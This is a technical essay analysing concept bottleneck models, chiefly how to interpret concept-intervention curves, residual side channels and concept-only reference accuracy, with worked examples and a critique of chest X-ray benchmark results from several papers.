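The two factors of 1.25 agree because of how this target combines the bits. With the same bits and error rates, the target could instead be whether at least one of C and U is present, which is closer to asking whether a chest film shows any finding. The answer would then be yes for three quarters of images.

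Even when the concept-only model predicts that C is absent, the probability that the correct answer is yes is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. The model therefore answers yes for every image and is right 75% of the time. If a person confirms that C is absent, that probability drops to 0.5, so yes and no are equally likely to be correct. Accuracy stays at 75%, and the correction seems useless.

| Model | Accuracy, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
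|---|---|---|
| Concept-only | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.70, 0.83 |
| Complementary residual | 0.86, 0.95 | 0.87, 0.97 |

Only the model with the residual pathway improves in accuracy, but the concept-only model gains more in AUROC, 13 points against 10. The results can differ because accuracy changes only when a correction moves a prediction across the cutoff, while AUROC also reflects improvements in the ranking. Comparing relative rises doesn't resolve the difference, since they also favour a different model under each measure.

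So neither kind of rise isolates the use of concepts on every task. A difference between two rises is easiest to interpret when the models start at about the same level and make the same concept errors.

### What an end point above the reference shows

The end point supports a firmer conclusion, though it is about the residual. When a person supplies all the true concept values and nothing else from the image reaches the head, the head must treat all images with the same values c alike. Its best choice is the class most common among them. Averaged over the images, no head can be more accurate than

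R = E[ max over y of P(y | c) ]

R is the concept-only reference for accuracy. It equals 0.50 in the four-class example because each value of C leaves two equally likely classes. A fully corrected model that scores above R must be using information outside the true concepts to distinguish classes among images with identical concept values.

With cross-entropy, the gap can also be measured in bits. The reference is then the uncertainty about the class that remains once C is known, which is 1 bit in the four-class example. The fully corrected model with the complementary residual has a loss of 0.47 bits, so its residual supplies at least 0.53 bits of class information that C lacks. The total amount of such information in the image is I(Y;X|C), the quantity that defines completeness.

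The rule doesn't work in reverse. Consider a model whose residual predicts U correctly 90% of the time and whose head doesn't use C. It gets both bits right with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, before and after correction. That is below the reference of 0.50, even though all the information the model uses about the image comes from outside the concept.

The test can't detect anything when the true concepts fully determine the target, because the reference is then 100% and no end point can exceed it. This matters because models do use residuals they don't need. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, found that models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their side channels even when the concepts were sufficient and the head was flexible enough to use them. They also point out that a model can respond strongly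 to interventions while its side channel carries much of the information needed for the task.

The ceiling R applies only at the right end of the curve, where every concept has been corrected. Before any correction, no true concepts have been supplied, and the best accuracy possible with no information is 0.25 in the four-class example. The concept-only model scores 0.40 there, even without a residual, because it predicts C from the image. In the middle of the curve, its accuracy can also exceed what the supplied concepts alone allow, because the uncorrected concepts still carry information from the image.

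Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, use the same kind of reference along the whole curve, but as a floor. They call a model's intervenability bounded if, after someone corrects any subset of the concepts, the model is at least as accurate as the best classifier given only those true values. For a model below this floor, ignoring the image and using only the supplied values would give higher accuracy. The two uses are consistent at the right end of the curve, where R is both the least one should expect from a good model and the most a strict bottleneck can reach.

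A start above R shows that the model has information beyond the true concept labels, which could be in a residual or in the predicted concept scores. In a soft CBM, only an added residual survives a full correction and can keep the end point above R.

### Estimating the reference

For real images nobody knows P(y | c), so R has to come from a trained model. This model is a head trained to predict the target from the true concepts in the training data, with its settings chosen on a validation set. Its performance should be measured on the same held-out images, and with the same measure, as the intervention curve.

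An independently trained CBM already contains such a head, so the end point of its curve, where every concept is corrected, estimates the reference. Espinosa Zarlenga uses it this way when he infers leakage from a hybrid CBM whose curve ends higher on the bird task. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses the accuracy of a predictor trained on true concepts to indicate how complete a concept set is. When only some concepts are corrected, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues approximate the best classifier with a masked network that takes only those concepts as input.

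Marcou and colleagues report such a reference for two datasets from which they removed most of the concepts. They kept 22 of the 112 concepts in CUB and 9 of the 85 in AwA2, a set of photographs of 50 kinds of animal. The accuracies before any correction are averages over three training runs.

| Dataset | Linear head on true concepts | Hard CBM, before correction | Residual model, before correction |
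|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, 22 concepts | 84.9% | 47.9% | 68.2% |
| AwA2, 9 concepts | 76.2% | 68.2% | 91.8% |

On AwA2, the residual model starts almost 16 points above the reference, so it uses information that the nine concept labels lack. On CUB, it starts well below the reference, so the starting point alone can't show whether it uses such information. But after full correction it passes 90%, which is above what the 22 true concepts can give.

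The hard CBM on AwA2 can gain at most about 8 points, since using the true concepts raises a linear head's accuracy only from 68.2% to 76.2%. The residual model also has about 8 points of room, but because it starts at 91.8% and cannot exceed 100%. Similar rises on this dataset would therefore be weak evidence that the two models use concepts similarly.

A head that is too simple, badly trained or overfitted to a small training set scores below the best possible predictor, so the estimate of R is too low. An end point above that estimate may then reflect a weak head instead of outside information.

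Debot and Marra give a minimal case with two yes/no concepts, where the target is whether exactly one of them is present. The true concepts determine the target, so R is 100%, but a linear head on the concepts alone can get at most three of the four combinations right. If the model also has a side channel with one unit for "first but not second" and another for "second but not first", a linear head only has to add these two units to answer correctly. The model then beats the linear reference by 25 points when all four combinations are equally common, even though its side channel contains only combinations of the named concepts.

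Debot and Marra found the same problem on MNIST-Addition, where the input is two images of handwritten digits and the target is their sum. The concepts are the digits, so they are enough to determine the target. Models whose heads were only as expressive as a linear model were either accurate and completely dependent on their side channels, or independent of them and very inaccurate. When Debot and Marra penalised use of the side channel, models with more flexible heads reached high accuracy without it.

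The remedy is to fit several kinds of head, from a linear one to a neural network, and keep the one that does best on the validation set. If the reference keeps rising as the head gets more flexible, the simpler heads were underfitting. When there are few concepts, a lookup table that stores the most common class for each combination of concepts is a useful check. But thirteen yes/no concepts allow 8,192 combinations, so many rows would have little or no data.

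A linear head is less of a worry in Marcou and colleagues' bird experiment because each species has one fixed pattern of concept labels. A linear head can choose the species whose pattern is closest to the supplied values, and when those values are true, the match is exact. It can then confuse only species with identical patterns, which a more flexible head can't separate either.

Even a perfectly estimated reference shows only what the concept labels can give, and a yes/no label may leave out part of what its name suggests. A label for edema, for example, doesn't record how much fluid there is. A residual that measures the amount could lift the end point above the reference, even though the amount of fluid is hardly separate from the idea of edema.

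### A simulation with complete and incomplete concepts

Laguna and colleagues ran a simulation in which they controlled whether the concepts were complete. They drew 50,000 data points, each consisting of 1,500 numbers, from a random Gaussian distribution. They generated the concepts and the target in two ways, which they call bottleneck and incomplete.

In the bottleneck mechanism, a neural network with random weights turns the 1,500 inputs into 30 numbers. Each number becomes a yes/no concept, depending on whether it reaches its median. A second random network turns the 30 concepts into one number, and the target is whether this number reaches its median. The concepts determine the target exactly, so the concept-only reference is an AUROC of 1.

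In the incomplete mechanism, the first network produces 120 yes/no variables and the second computes the target from all of them. Only 30 have names and labels. The other 90 correspond to U in the two-bit example, because the inputs determine them but no correction supplies their values.

A simplified calculation gives a rough idea of how much the missing variables limit prediction. Suppose the 120 variables were independent and the target were whether at least half of them are present. Someone who knew 30 of them perfectly could then predict the target with an accuracy of about 67% and an AUROC of about 0.73. The simulated variables are correlated and the second network is nonlinear, so the actual reference will differ from these figures, but it could still be well below 1.

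Laguna and colleagues ran ten simulations of each mechanism. They corrected random subsets of concepts in a black box (through a probe), a jointly trained CBM, a post-hoc CBM and a black box fine-tuned for intervenability.

| Model | AUROC before correction, bottleneck | Response to corrections, bottleneck | Response to corrections, incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 0.686 | Improves, but much less than the CBM | Improves, and outperforms the CBM |
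| CBM | 0.713 | Improves strongly | Performs worse than the black box |
| Post-hoc CBM | 0.707 | Improves slightly less than the fine-tuned model | Gets worse |
| Fine-tuned black box | 0.695 | Improves about as much as the CBM | Improves more than the black box, and outperforms the CBM |

The bottleneck results are easier to interpret. The four models start within 0.03 of each other, which is less than the standard deviations across simulations (0.04 to 0.05). Since the concepts are complete, a higher end point cannot come from information about the target that the concepts lack.

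The CBM also predicted the concepts better than a probe on the black box, with an AUROC of 0.837 against 0.716. It had fewer concept errors to fix and still gained more from corrections, which is good evidence that its head responds better to the concepts. This is unsurprising, because the model has the same structure as the process that generated the data.

The CBM had concept labels for all 30,000 training points, though, while the post-hoc methods used a validation set of 10,000. When Laguna and colleagues shrank the validation set and trained a CBM on the same few points, the CBM did worse, and the post-hoc CBM's response to corrections dropped considerably. The fine-tuned model still improved with 0.5% of the validation set, about 50 points.

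In the incomplete mechanism, the black box's lead over the CBM is not evidence that it uses concepts better, because its activations can carry information about all 120 variables, while the CBM's head receives only 30 concept scores. In the two-bit example's terms, the black box has a larger b. Edits through a linear probe leave most of that information in place, so the lead can persist across the whole curve. Even if the edits had no effect on its output, the black box could still finish ahead of the CBM, just as the redundant model finished at 0.72 against 0.50.

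Laguna and colleagues conclude that their method works better when the concepts don't capture everything relevant to the target. This is fair as a claim about predictions, and someone who only wants accurate answers after corrections should prefer the fine-tuned black box here.

A head trained on the 30 true concepts would make the results for the incomplete mechanism easier to interpret, and the simulation has everything needed to train one. The fully corrected CBM could serve as a substitute. In a separate test on synthetic data, CBMs trained independently, sequentially and jointly had comparable intervention results, which suggests that joint training did not harm the CBM much there. If the same holds for the incomplete mechanism, a black box that clearly outperforms the CBM after all concepts are corrected is using information outside the 30 concepts.

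Comparing the black box with its fine-tuned version gives better evidence of concept use. Fine-tuning changes only the head, so both versions have the same activations and the same information about the 90 unnamed variables. A steeper curve after fine-tuning must therefore come from the retrained head.

Retraining on the target probably does not explain the gain by itself. Two other fine-tuning methods used the same validation data, one training the network to predict concepts and target together and the other appending the concepts to the activations. In the incomplete mechanism, both gained less from corrections than the untouched black box did. The post-hoc CBM's performance fell, possibly because of leakage, and adding a linear residual did not prevent the drop.

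## The comparison on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR

On chest X-rays, the post-hoc CBM of Laguna and colleagues behaved much as it had in the simulation with missing concepts. Correcting the concepts helped it slightly, did nothing or made it worse, with or without a residual. However, the program that labelled the X-rays derives the target from the other labels, so the thirteen concept labels may be complete. The intervention curves therefore may not be evidence that the concepts leave out much of what matters for the target.

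### Films and labels

The task comes from *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022). They built a system that chooses which concept a person should label next, based on how uncertain the concept's prediction is, how much its value would change the final prediction and how much the label costs. On CheXpert, they used "No Finding" as the target and the other thirteen labels as concepts. After consulting medical experts, they set the cost of labelling each concept at 1, 3 or 10 units, because anyone can recognise a fracture or a support device, while other labels need a radiologist.

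Laguna and colleagues used this target and these concepts for both CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR but selected films more strictly, keeping only each patient's most recent film and dropping every film with an uncertain label. This left 49,408 films from CheXpert and 54,276 from MIMIC-CXR. They split each dataset 80/10/10 into training, validation and test sets, so the MIMIC-CXR models had about 43,400 films for training and about 5,400 in each of the other two sets.

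Dropping uncertain labels removes many films, often the difficult ones that a radiologist would probably want help with. In *CheXpert*, Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) report that 12.8% of training studies had an uncertain label for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) and only 6.8% had a positive one. Most of the uncertain labels for cardiomegaly were borderline cases, such as a report of "minimal cardiac enlargement".

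### Training data and starting scores

Every model used a ResNet-18 trained from random initial weights, with four further layers on top. The models differed in the X-rays and labels they learned from. These are the MIMIC-CXR results before any correction, averaged over ten initialisations.

| Model | Training data | Concept AUROC | Concept average precision | Target AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
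| Black box | Training set, target labels only | 0.743 | 0.170 | 0.789 |
| CBM, jointly trained | Training set, target and concept labels | 0.744 | 0.224 | 0.765 |
| Post-hoc CBM | The black box, plus probes and a new head trained on the validation set | 0.707 | 0.154 | 0.801 |
| Fine-tuned for intervenability | The black box, plus a probe and a retrained head, both from the validation set | 0.744 | 0.172 | 0.808 |

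Laguna and colleagues do not say explicitly which X-rays they used to train the post-hoc CBM. In the simulation, though, it responded less to corrections when they shrank the validation set, so they almost certainly trained it on that set.

The AUROC values have standard deviations of at most 0.007. These measure how much the results vary with the random starting weights, not with the group of patients.

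The CBM was trained on about eight times as many concept-labelled X-rays as the post-hoc methods, yet it has the lowest target AUROC of the four. The fine-tuned network's AUROC is 0.043 higher than the CBM's before correction, so any comparison of their scores after correction includes this initial difference.

The post-hoc CBM has the worst concept scores but the second-best target score. Its probes may carry information about the target beyond the concepts, as soft scores often do. The mismatch could also come from the concept AUROC being an unweighted average over the thirteen concepts, so that a rare label counts as much as a common one. In the CheXpert training data, "pleural other" is positive in 1.3% of studies and lung opacity in 49.4%. If label frequencies in MIMIC-CXR are similarly uneven, a model could predict the rare labels badly and still do well on the target.

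Two of the models also score higher than the black box they were built on. Their heads were trained on validation films that the image network had never seen, but the new films do not explain the improvement by themselves. Two other methods used the same films and scored below the black box: appending the concepts to the activations (target AUROC 0.773) and training the network to predict concepts and target together (0.785).

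### What the corrections did

Laguna and colleagues corrected random subsets of concepts in all the models. They plot the results and describe the main patterns in words, but don't include a table of end points.

| Model | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | No benefit from corrections | No benefit from corrections |
| Fine-tuned for intervenability | Clear benefit, surpassing the CBM | Clear benefit, surpassing the CBM |
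| Post-hoc CBM, with or without a residual | A slight gain, no effect or a loss | No effect or a loss |

Laguna and colleagues plotted results for PCBM-h, the version with a linear residual, on four datasets: their synthetic data, AwA2, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. On all four, the residual slightly raised average predictive performance but did not significantly change the steepness of the intervention curves.

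They write that they chose datasets on which the plain post-hoc CBM had responded poorly to corrections. This is true of the chest X-rays but odd for AwA2, where they had found post-hoc CBMs accurate and responsive. Because the plain model already responded poorly on the chest X-rays, the results there can't show whether adding a residual would weaken a good response.

The result fits the algebra of PCBM-h, in which the residual cancels out of the change in output when a concept is corrected. This also holds for a nonlinear concept head, provided that the model adds the residual to the head's output. On the chest X-rays, the residual slightly raised the level of performance.

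### How the labeller fills in "No Finding"

The labels in both collections come from the program that Irvin and colleagues wrote for CheXpert. It searches the summary of a radiologist's report (the "Impression" section) for phrases that refer to each observation. Hand-written rules then classify each mention as positive, negative or uncertain. The program labels an observation positive if it has at least one positive mention, and uncertain if it has no positive mentions but at least one uncertain mention.

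The program uses a different rule for "No Finding". It assigns this label when none of the twelve pathologies (the thirteen concepts minus support devices) is positive or uncertain. A film that shows only a pacemaker is therefore labeled "No Finding", but old rib fractures rule the label out.

Laguna and colleagues dropped all films with uncertain labels. For the remaining films, the rule reduces to a single logical "or":

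finding = 1 if at least one of the twelve pathology labels is 1, and 0 otherwise

The concept labels therefore determine the target exactly, if the released labels follow the rule Irvin and colleagues describe. The concept set is then complete, I(Y;X|C) is zero, and the concept-only reference is an AUROC of 1.

Whether the target is the exact "or" of the twelve pathology labels depends on how an experimenter treats uncertain labels. Chauhan and colleagues changed them all to 0. Suppose a report mentions only possible mild edema. The labeller marks edema as uncertain and does not assign "No Finding". After the change, all twelve pathology labels are 0, as they are for a healthy patient, but the target still indicates a finding. No head can distinguish these two cases using the concepts alone, so the reference falls somewhat below 1. Changing uncertain labels to 1 instead would restore the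 exact "or".

### What a full correction should achieve

A linear head can compute this target. For example, it could start with a logit of −5, add 10 for each pathology present, and give support devices a weight of zero. A film with no pathology would then get a probability of 0.7%, and a film with one pathology 99.3%. So the usual concern that the head may be too simple to reach the reference doesn't apply here.

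If a fully corrected CBM or post-hoc CBM scores well below 1 on this task, the fault lies with its head, because the supplied values contain all the information needed and the rule is very simple. The head either never learned the rule or learned it in a form that fails when given true labels of 0 and 1.

The size of the shortfall can be turned into a share of films. After a full correction, every film without a finding gets the same score from a strict bottleneck, if we set support devices aside. The AUROC then falls below 1 only because some films with a finding score below that value or tie with it:

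AUROC = 1 − (share of finding films scored below) − ½ (share of finding films tied)

Suppose the post-hoc CBM's curve on MIMIC-CXR ended where it began, at about 0.80. Then between 20% and 40% of the films with a finding would score no higher than a film with every pathology absent, even though the head had received at least one "present" for each film with a finding. The description of the curve as slightly rising, flat or falling suggests a share of roughly this size.

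Other results on CheXpert suggest that a strict bottleneck can respond well to corrections. Chauhan and colleagues trained their head separately, on true concept labels, and report a substantial improvement from as few as five well-chosen corrections. Across their experiments, some corrections lowered accuracy, which they attribute partly to concepts that are rare in the training data. They selected films and chose concepts differently from Laguna and colleagues, so their results are only indirect evidence that the post-hoc CBM's trouble comes from how its head was trained.

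### A rule that ignores the film

Partial corrections also have a floor, which is the performance achievable from the supplied labels alone. For example, a rule could predict "finding" if any supplied pathology label is positive and give every other film the same low score, without using the image.

For a film with one positive pathology label, k random corrections out of thirteen include that label with probability k/13. With two positive labels, the probability of including at least one of them is

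P = 1 − (13 − k)(12 − k) / 156

Films without a finding always get the low score, so the rule's AUROC is (1 + P)/2.

| Random corrections | AUROC if each finding film has one positive label | AUROC if each finding film has two |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 13 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

From the label counts that Irvin and colleagues give, CheXpert studies with a finding have just under two positive pathology labels on average. That average is before any filtering, and MIMIC-CXR will differ somewhat, so the table is only a rough guide. But even with one positive label per film, the rule reaches 0.81 after eight corrections, which equals the best uncorrected score on MIMIC-CXR. From that point on, a post-hoc CBM whose curve stays near 0.80 would do worse than this rule, which ignores the film.

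### Supplying part of the answer

This calculation also shows a weakness in the benchmark. A film with edema has a finding by definition, so when an experimenter inserts a positive edema label, the "correction" already contains the answer and the head only has to output it.

Laguna and colleagues argue for correcting concepts instead of overriding a wrong prediction because concepts and target are often linked in nonlinear ways that a specialist may not know. This is a good reason, but it has little force here because a radiologist who has marked edema on a film already knows that the film is abnormal.

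Because the concept labels and the target come from the same report, they also share mistakes. Suppose a film's only abnormality is a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), and the program misses the phrase that describes it. The effusion label becomes 0 and the target becomes "no finding". An experimenter who then sets the effusion concept to its label of 0 moves the model towards the wrong answer for the patient, but the benchmark counts this as an improvement.

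These errors are not negligible. Irvin and colleagues compared the program with two radiologists' annotations of 1,000 reports. The program's average F1 score, which combines missed and false detections into a number between 0 and 1, was 0.948 for detecting whether a report mentions an observation. For "No Finding" it was 0.769, the lowest of the fourteen observations. An AUROC of 1 after full correction would therefore show perfect agreement with the program but somewhat less agreement with a radiologist.

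CheXpert also has a test set of 500 studies that radiologists labelled from the images themselves. Supplying those labels as corrections, while keeping the report-derived target, would remove the shared mistakes but not the more serious problem that the target is a summary of the concepts.

### A result that does not fit

If the "or" rule holds in the data, one reported result is hard to explain. In the variant that appends concepts to the activations, about half of the concept slots hold ground-truth labels during fine-tuning. Any pathology slot with a 1 determines the target, while the activations alone reach an AUROC of only about 0.79 on MIMIC-CXR. Fine-tuning should therefore make the head rely heavily on the slots, and its predictions should improve sharply when someone fills them with the true labels.

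Yet Laguna and colleagues describe the post-hoc techniques other than their own as ineffective or even harmful on chest X-rays. Training may have failed to find a very easy rule, or the labels used in the experiment may not follow the rule exactly, for example because of how the processing handled observations that a report never mentions. Anyone with the data can check the labels by counting the films whose target disagrees with their twelve pathology labels. Until someone does, a reference of 1 for this benchmark is well founded in theory but unconfirmed.

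The CBM results leave a similar question open. On MIMIC-CXR, Laguna and colleagues found comparable intervention results for CBMs trained independently, sequentially and jointly. The independent CBM learns its head from true concept labels, and 43,400 films should be enough to learn an "or" of the concepts. If its curve ends near 1, the curve for the joint CBM in the main comparison should too. The fine-tuned network could then hardly beat the joint CBM at the right end, so its lead would have to be at the start and in the middle. If all three CBMs end well below 1, their results give another reason to check the labels.

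### What the residual can add when the labels are complete

A residual is meant to supply information that the concepts lack. On this benchmark, the rule determines the target from the twelve true concept labels, so a residual can only help predict the target by carrying information about those same labels. Any useful residual here is therefore redundant with them.

The residual pathway can still help before a correction, because thirteen separate probabilities describe a film less well than thirteen true labels. Suppose a model gives edema and pleural effusion a probability of 0.5 each and every other finding a probability of 0. If the two always occur together in films like this one, the chance of at least one finding is 0.5. If they are independent, it is 0.75, and if the film must show exactly one of them, it is 1. The concept head receives the same probabilities in all three cases. The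 activations may distinguish the cases, perhaps because the film is plainly abnormal and only the type of abnormality is uncertain.

This advantage disappears once a person has corrected both concepts. A head that computes the "or" then ranks perfectly, and adding a residual could only preserve or worsen that ranking. If a residual does raise the score after a full correction, it is compensating for a head that combines the concepts incorrectly.

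So the small gain from the residual on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR is not evidence that the thirteen concepts miss something important about the target. The resemblance between the chest X-ray curves and those from the simulation with incomplete concepts is not evidence of this either, because a badly trained head can also produce a flat or falling curve when the concepts are complete.

The same films could provide a better test. If an experimenter left lung opacity off the concept list but kept the target unchanged, films whose only positive label is lung opacity would have the same concept labels as healthy films. A residual could then contribute information that the concept head lacks. The experimenter could also compute the new concept-only reference from the labels, by counting how often a finding occurs with each combination of the remaining twelve concepts.

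### Where the fine-tuned network's lead comes from

The black box didn't benefit from corrections. Laguna and colleagues suggest that its predictions may not depend strongly on the thirteen attributes. This needs some qualification because the labelling rule makes the target a summary of twelve of those attributes. A network that predicts the target with an AUROC of 0.789 must be using something in the image that is correlated with them.

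More likely, the edits miss this evidence because it lies outside the probe directions. The head may also use signs that merely accompany disease. For example, more than half of the CheXpert studies show a support device, and if sicker patients have more tubes and wires, a network can learn to predict a finding from those. Setting edema to present in such a network would change little.

After fine-tuning, the same network responded clearly to corrections. As in the simulation, the steeper curve must come from the retrained head. The improvement also held when the method used cosine instead of Euclidean distance to compare old and new activations. This is the best evidence in the chest experiments that a model learned to use supplied concepts better.

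The fine-tuned network's lead over the CBM is harder to interpret. On MIMIC-CXR, it already led by 0.043 before anyone corrected a concept. Laguna and colleagues also judge corrections more effective in the fine-tuned network, so the lead presumably grows along at least part of the curve. But after the same correction, the fine-tuned head still receives image evidence from outside the probe directions, while the CBM's head receives only concept values.

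That retained evidence is most useful in the middle of the curve, when many concepts are still uncorrected. Suppose someone has confirmed that five pathologies are absent. The fine-tuned network can still use everything in its activations that bears on the other seven, whereas the CBM has only a probability for each. The network could therefore still perform better even if both heads used the five supplied values equally well. The published curves combine this advantage with any difference in how the heads respond to those values, and comparing the curves' heights or slopes can't separate the two.

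### Concept scores that share a region

Corrections are easier to interpret if each concept score responds to its own part of the film. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, tested whether scores do this using saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that contributed most to a prediction. They trained CBMs on two versions of CheXpert. One kept each film's own labels, and the other used films with the most common combinations of three, four or five present concepts, so that the same concepts repeatedly appeared together.

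In the models trained on the fixed combinations, the maps for all the present concepts highlighted much the same region. When edema and effusion always appear together in the training data, a model can predict both without learning which pixels belong to which. In the models trained on the original labels, the maps differed clearly between concepts.

The maps of the second group were still far from precise. Furby and colleagues compared them with outlines radiologists had drawn around the abnormalities. Even for the best-placed concepts, an average of less than 40% of the positive relevance fell inside the outline. In one example, the map for support devices missed the device altogether, though the model had also failed to detect it.

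The finding about shared regions thus applies to a deliberately altered version of CheXpert, and to ordinary CBMs, not post-hoc ones. But the same problem could arise in any chest X-ray dataset where certain findings usually appear together. If the edema and effusion scores both respond to the same hazy area, each contains evidence about the other. Correcting edema to "absent" then also removes some of the evidence for effusion, which the head may have been using.

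### "Post-intervention" scores from a retrained head

*Beyond Explanation* (2026) uses the word "intervention" in a way that could be confused with the interventions in the curves above. Thapa, Quest and colleagues built a CBM on a frozen chest X-ray network by mapping its features into the embedding space of BioMedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and text. Their dataset, CheXpert 5×200, has 1,000 films and five target findings, such as edema and atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung). They took ten concepts from the radiology reports.

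The procedure finds films that the model misclassifies. It ranks the concepts by how strongly they affect the score of the correct class, then tries setting the top ones to 0 or 1 until the prediction becomes correct. It stores the edited concept values with the correct label and retrains the head on these pairs.

| Overall result on CheXpert 5×200 | Accuracy | Macro F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
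| "Pre-intervention" | 57.0% | 59.0% | 82.0% |
| "Post-intervention" | 59.0% | 61.0% | 84.0% |

The second row describes the model with its retrained head. Nobody corrected a concept on the test films, so the rows are not points on an intervention curve. The procedure chooses values that produce the right class, whether or not they describe the film, so its edits are not corrections in the usual sense.

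The gains are also small. Two percentage points of accuracy amount to at most 20 of the 1,000 films, and Thapa and colleagues give no error estimates. For single findings, the AUROC rose from 0.84 to 0.90 for atelectasis and from 0.69 to 0.75 for consolidation, but fell from 0.83 to 0.80 for edema. They also did not compare against a head retrained on the same films with unedited concept values, so part of the gain may come from further training.

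## Testing whether a prediction depends on the concepts or the residual

The published chest X-ray curves all come from correct concept values. They can't show whether a head relies on the concepts or the residual, because both favour the right answer. An experimenter can learn more from wrong values, for example by giving the head one patient's concepts and another patient's residual. The prediction depends on the concepts if it fits the first patient and on the residual if it fits the second.

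All the tests below work on a finished model. An evaluator should start with the replacement tests, which are the easiest to interpret, and estimate mutual information last, because it is the hardest to get right.

### Swapping concepts and residuals between images

In *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) ran three replacement tests on hybrid CBMs, whose heads take the concepts and a residual side by side. The first replaces the predicted concepts with the true ones, as in an ordinary full correction. The second replaces them with the concepts the model predicted for another, randomly chosen image. The third keeps the concepts and replaces the residual with that of another image.

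The expected results depend on whether the concept set is complete. This table describes a model that uses its concepts fully and has nothing redundant in its residual.

| What the experimenter inserts | Complete concept set | Incomplete but useful concept set |
|---|---|---|
| True concepts | Accuracy equals that of a strict CBM given the true concepts | Accuracy exceeds that of the strict CBM, with no fixed target |
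| Concepts from another image | Accuracy falls to near chance | Accuracy falls by what the concepts contribute, or even to near chance |
| Residual from another image | Accuracy hardly changes | Accuracy falls, because the head needs information from the residual |

When the concepts are incomplete, the residual may be informative only in combination with them. CIFAR-100, for example, groups its 100 classes into 20 superclasses of five, such as fish and flowers. If the concepts are the superclasses, the residual may encode only a class's position within its superclass, such as third of five, which doesn't identify the class without the correct superclass. Randomizing the concepts then reduces accuracy to near chance.

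Some concept sets don't help predict the target at all. A good model ignores them, so randomizing the concepts doesn't change its accuracy, while randomizing the residual reduces accuracy to chance. With a complete concept set, the same two results would mean that the model bypasses its concepts. An evaluator therefore needs the concept-only reference before interpreting any of these tests.

In the two-bit example, where the class consists of a named bit C and an unnamed bit U, the tests give these accuracies:

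| Model | Predicted concept | True concept | Random concept | Random residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept-only | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.25 | (no residual) |
| Complementary residual | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Redundant residual, concept unit ignored | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.25 |

A random value of C is right half the time, so the model with the complementary residual scores 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. This is well above the chance level of 0.25, even though the model depends on C completely. A score above chance therefore does not show redundancy when the concept set is incomplete. A better test compares the score with the 0.90 that the same model reaches with true concepts. Random concepts halve this model's score, as expected when the head has no other source for C, while the redundant model stays at 0.72.

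An evaluator can also combine two of the replacements by inserting the true concepts and a random residual. The head then has no information about the image beyond its true concepts, so it can't exceed the concept-only reference of 0.50. The complementary model reaches 0.50, while the redundant model gets 0.25. A large shortfall from the reference shows that the head relies on the residual even for information that the concepts also contain.

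### Results on birds, knees and everyday objects

Zabounidis and colleagues ran the tests on the CUB birds, on knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI) and on CIFAR-100. They treated the concept sets for CUB and OAI as complete. For CIFAR-100 they used the 20 superclasses as concepts. Each superclass contains five classes, so a concept-only model can reach at most 20% accuracy, even when a person supplies the correct superclass.

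During training, the head received the true concepts, and the target loss could adjust the residual but not the concept predictor. This keeps extra information about the target out of the concept scores, so any leakage has to go through the residual. The models had residuals of 1 to 64 units.

One version had an ordinary residual. The other three each used a different method to separate the residual from the concepts.

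Whitening transforms the combined list of concept and residual values so that, across a batch of images, no two entries are correlated. If X holds these values, μ their means, and D and Λ the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of their covariance matrix, the transformed values are

X′ = D Λ^(−1/2) Dᵀ (X − μ)

Zabounidis and colleagues approximated this in a few steps and could stop early, because complete whitening can make training unstable.

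The decorrelation method adds a penalty to the loss on the squared entries of the matrix CᵀR / b, where C and R hold the concept and residual values for a batch of b images. The published formula leaves out the diagonal entries, which pair each concept with the residual unit of the same index. Taken literally, the formula would let each of these units copy its paired concept, though the omission may be a mistake.

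Both methods remove only linear dependence. Suppose a residual unit is 0 whenever edema is absent, and +1 or −1 with equal probability whenever edema is present. Its correlation with edema is zero, yet a nonlinear head can read edema from it perfectly. The third method therefore penalises an estimate of the mutual information between concepts and residual, which is zero only if the two are independent. A second network q learns to predict the residual r from the concepts c, and the estimate is

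E[log q(r | c)] over matching pairs − E[log q(r | c)] over mismatched pairs

If the concepts help q predict the residual, matching pairs get a higher average than mismatched pairs, and the penalty pushes the model to close the gap.

These are the accuracies, averaged over three training runs.

| Dataset | Model | Predicted concepts | True concepts | Random concepts | Random residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
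| CUB | Strict CBM | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.02 | – |
| | Ordinary residual | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| | Decorrelation | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| | Whitening | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| | Mutual-information penalty | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| OAI | Strict CBM | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.39 | – |
| | Ordinary residual | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| | Decorrelation | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| | Whitening | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
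| | Mutual-information penalty | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-100 | Strict CBM | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | – |
| | Ordinary residual | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| | Decorrelation | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| | Whitening | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| | Mutual-information penalty | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

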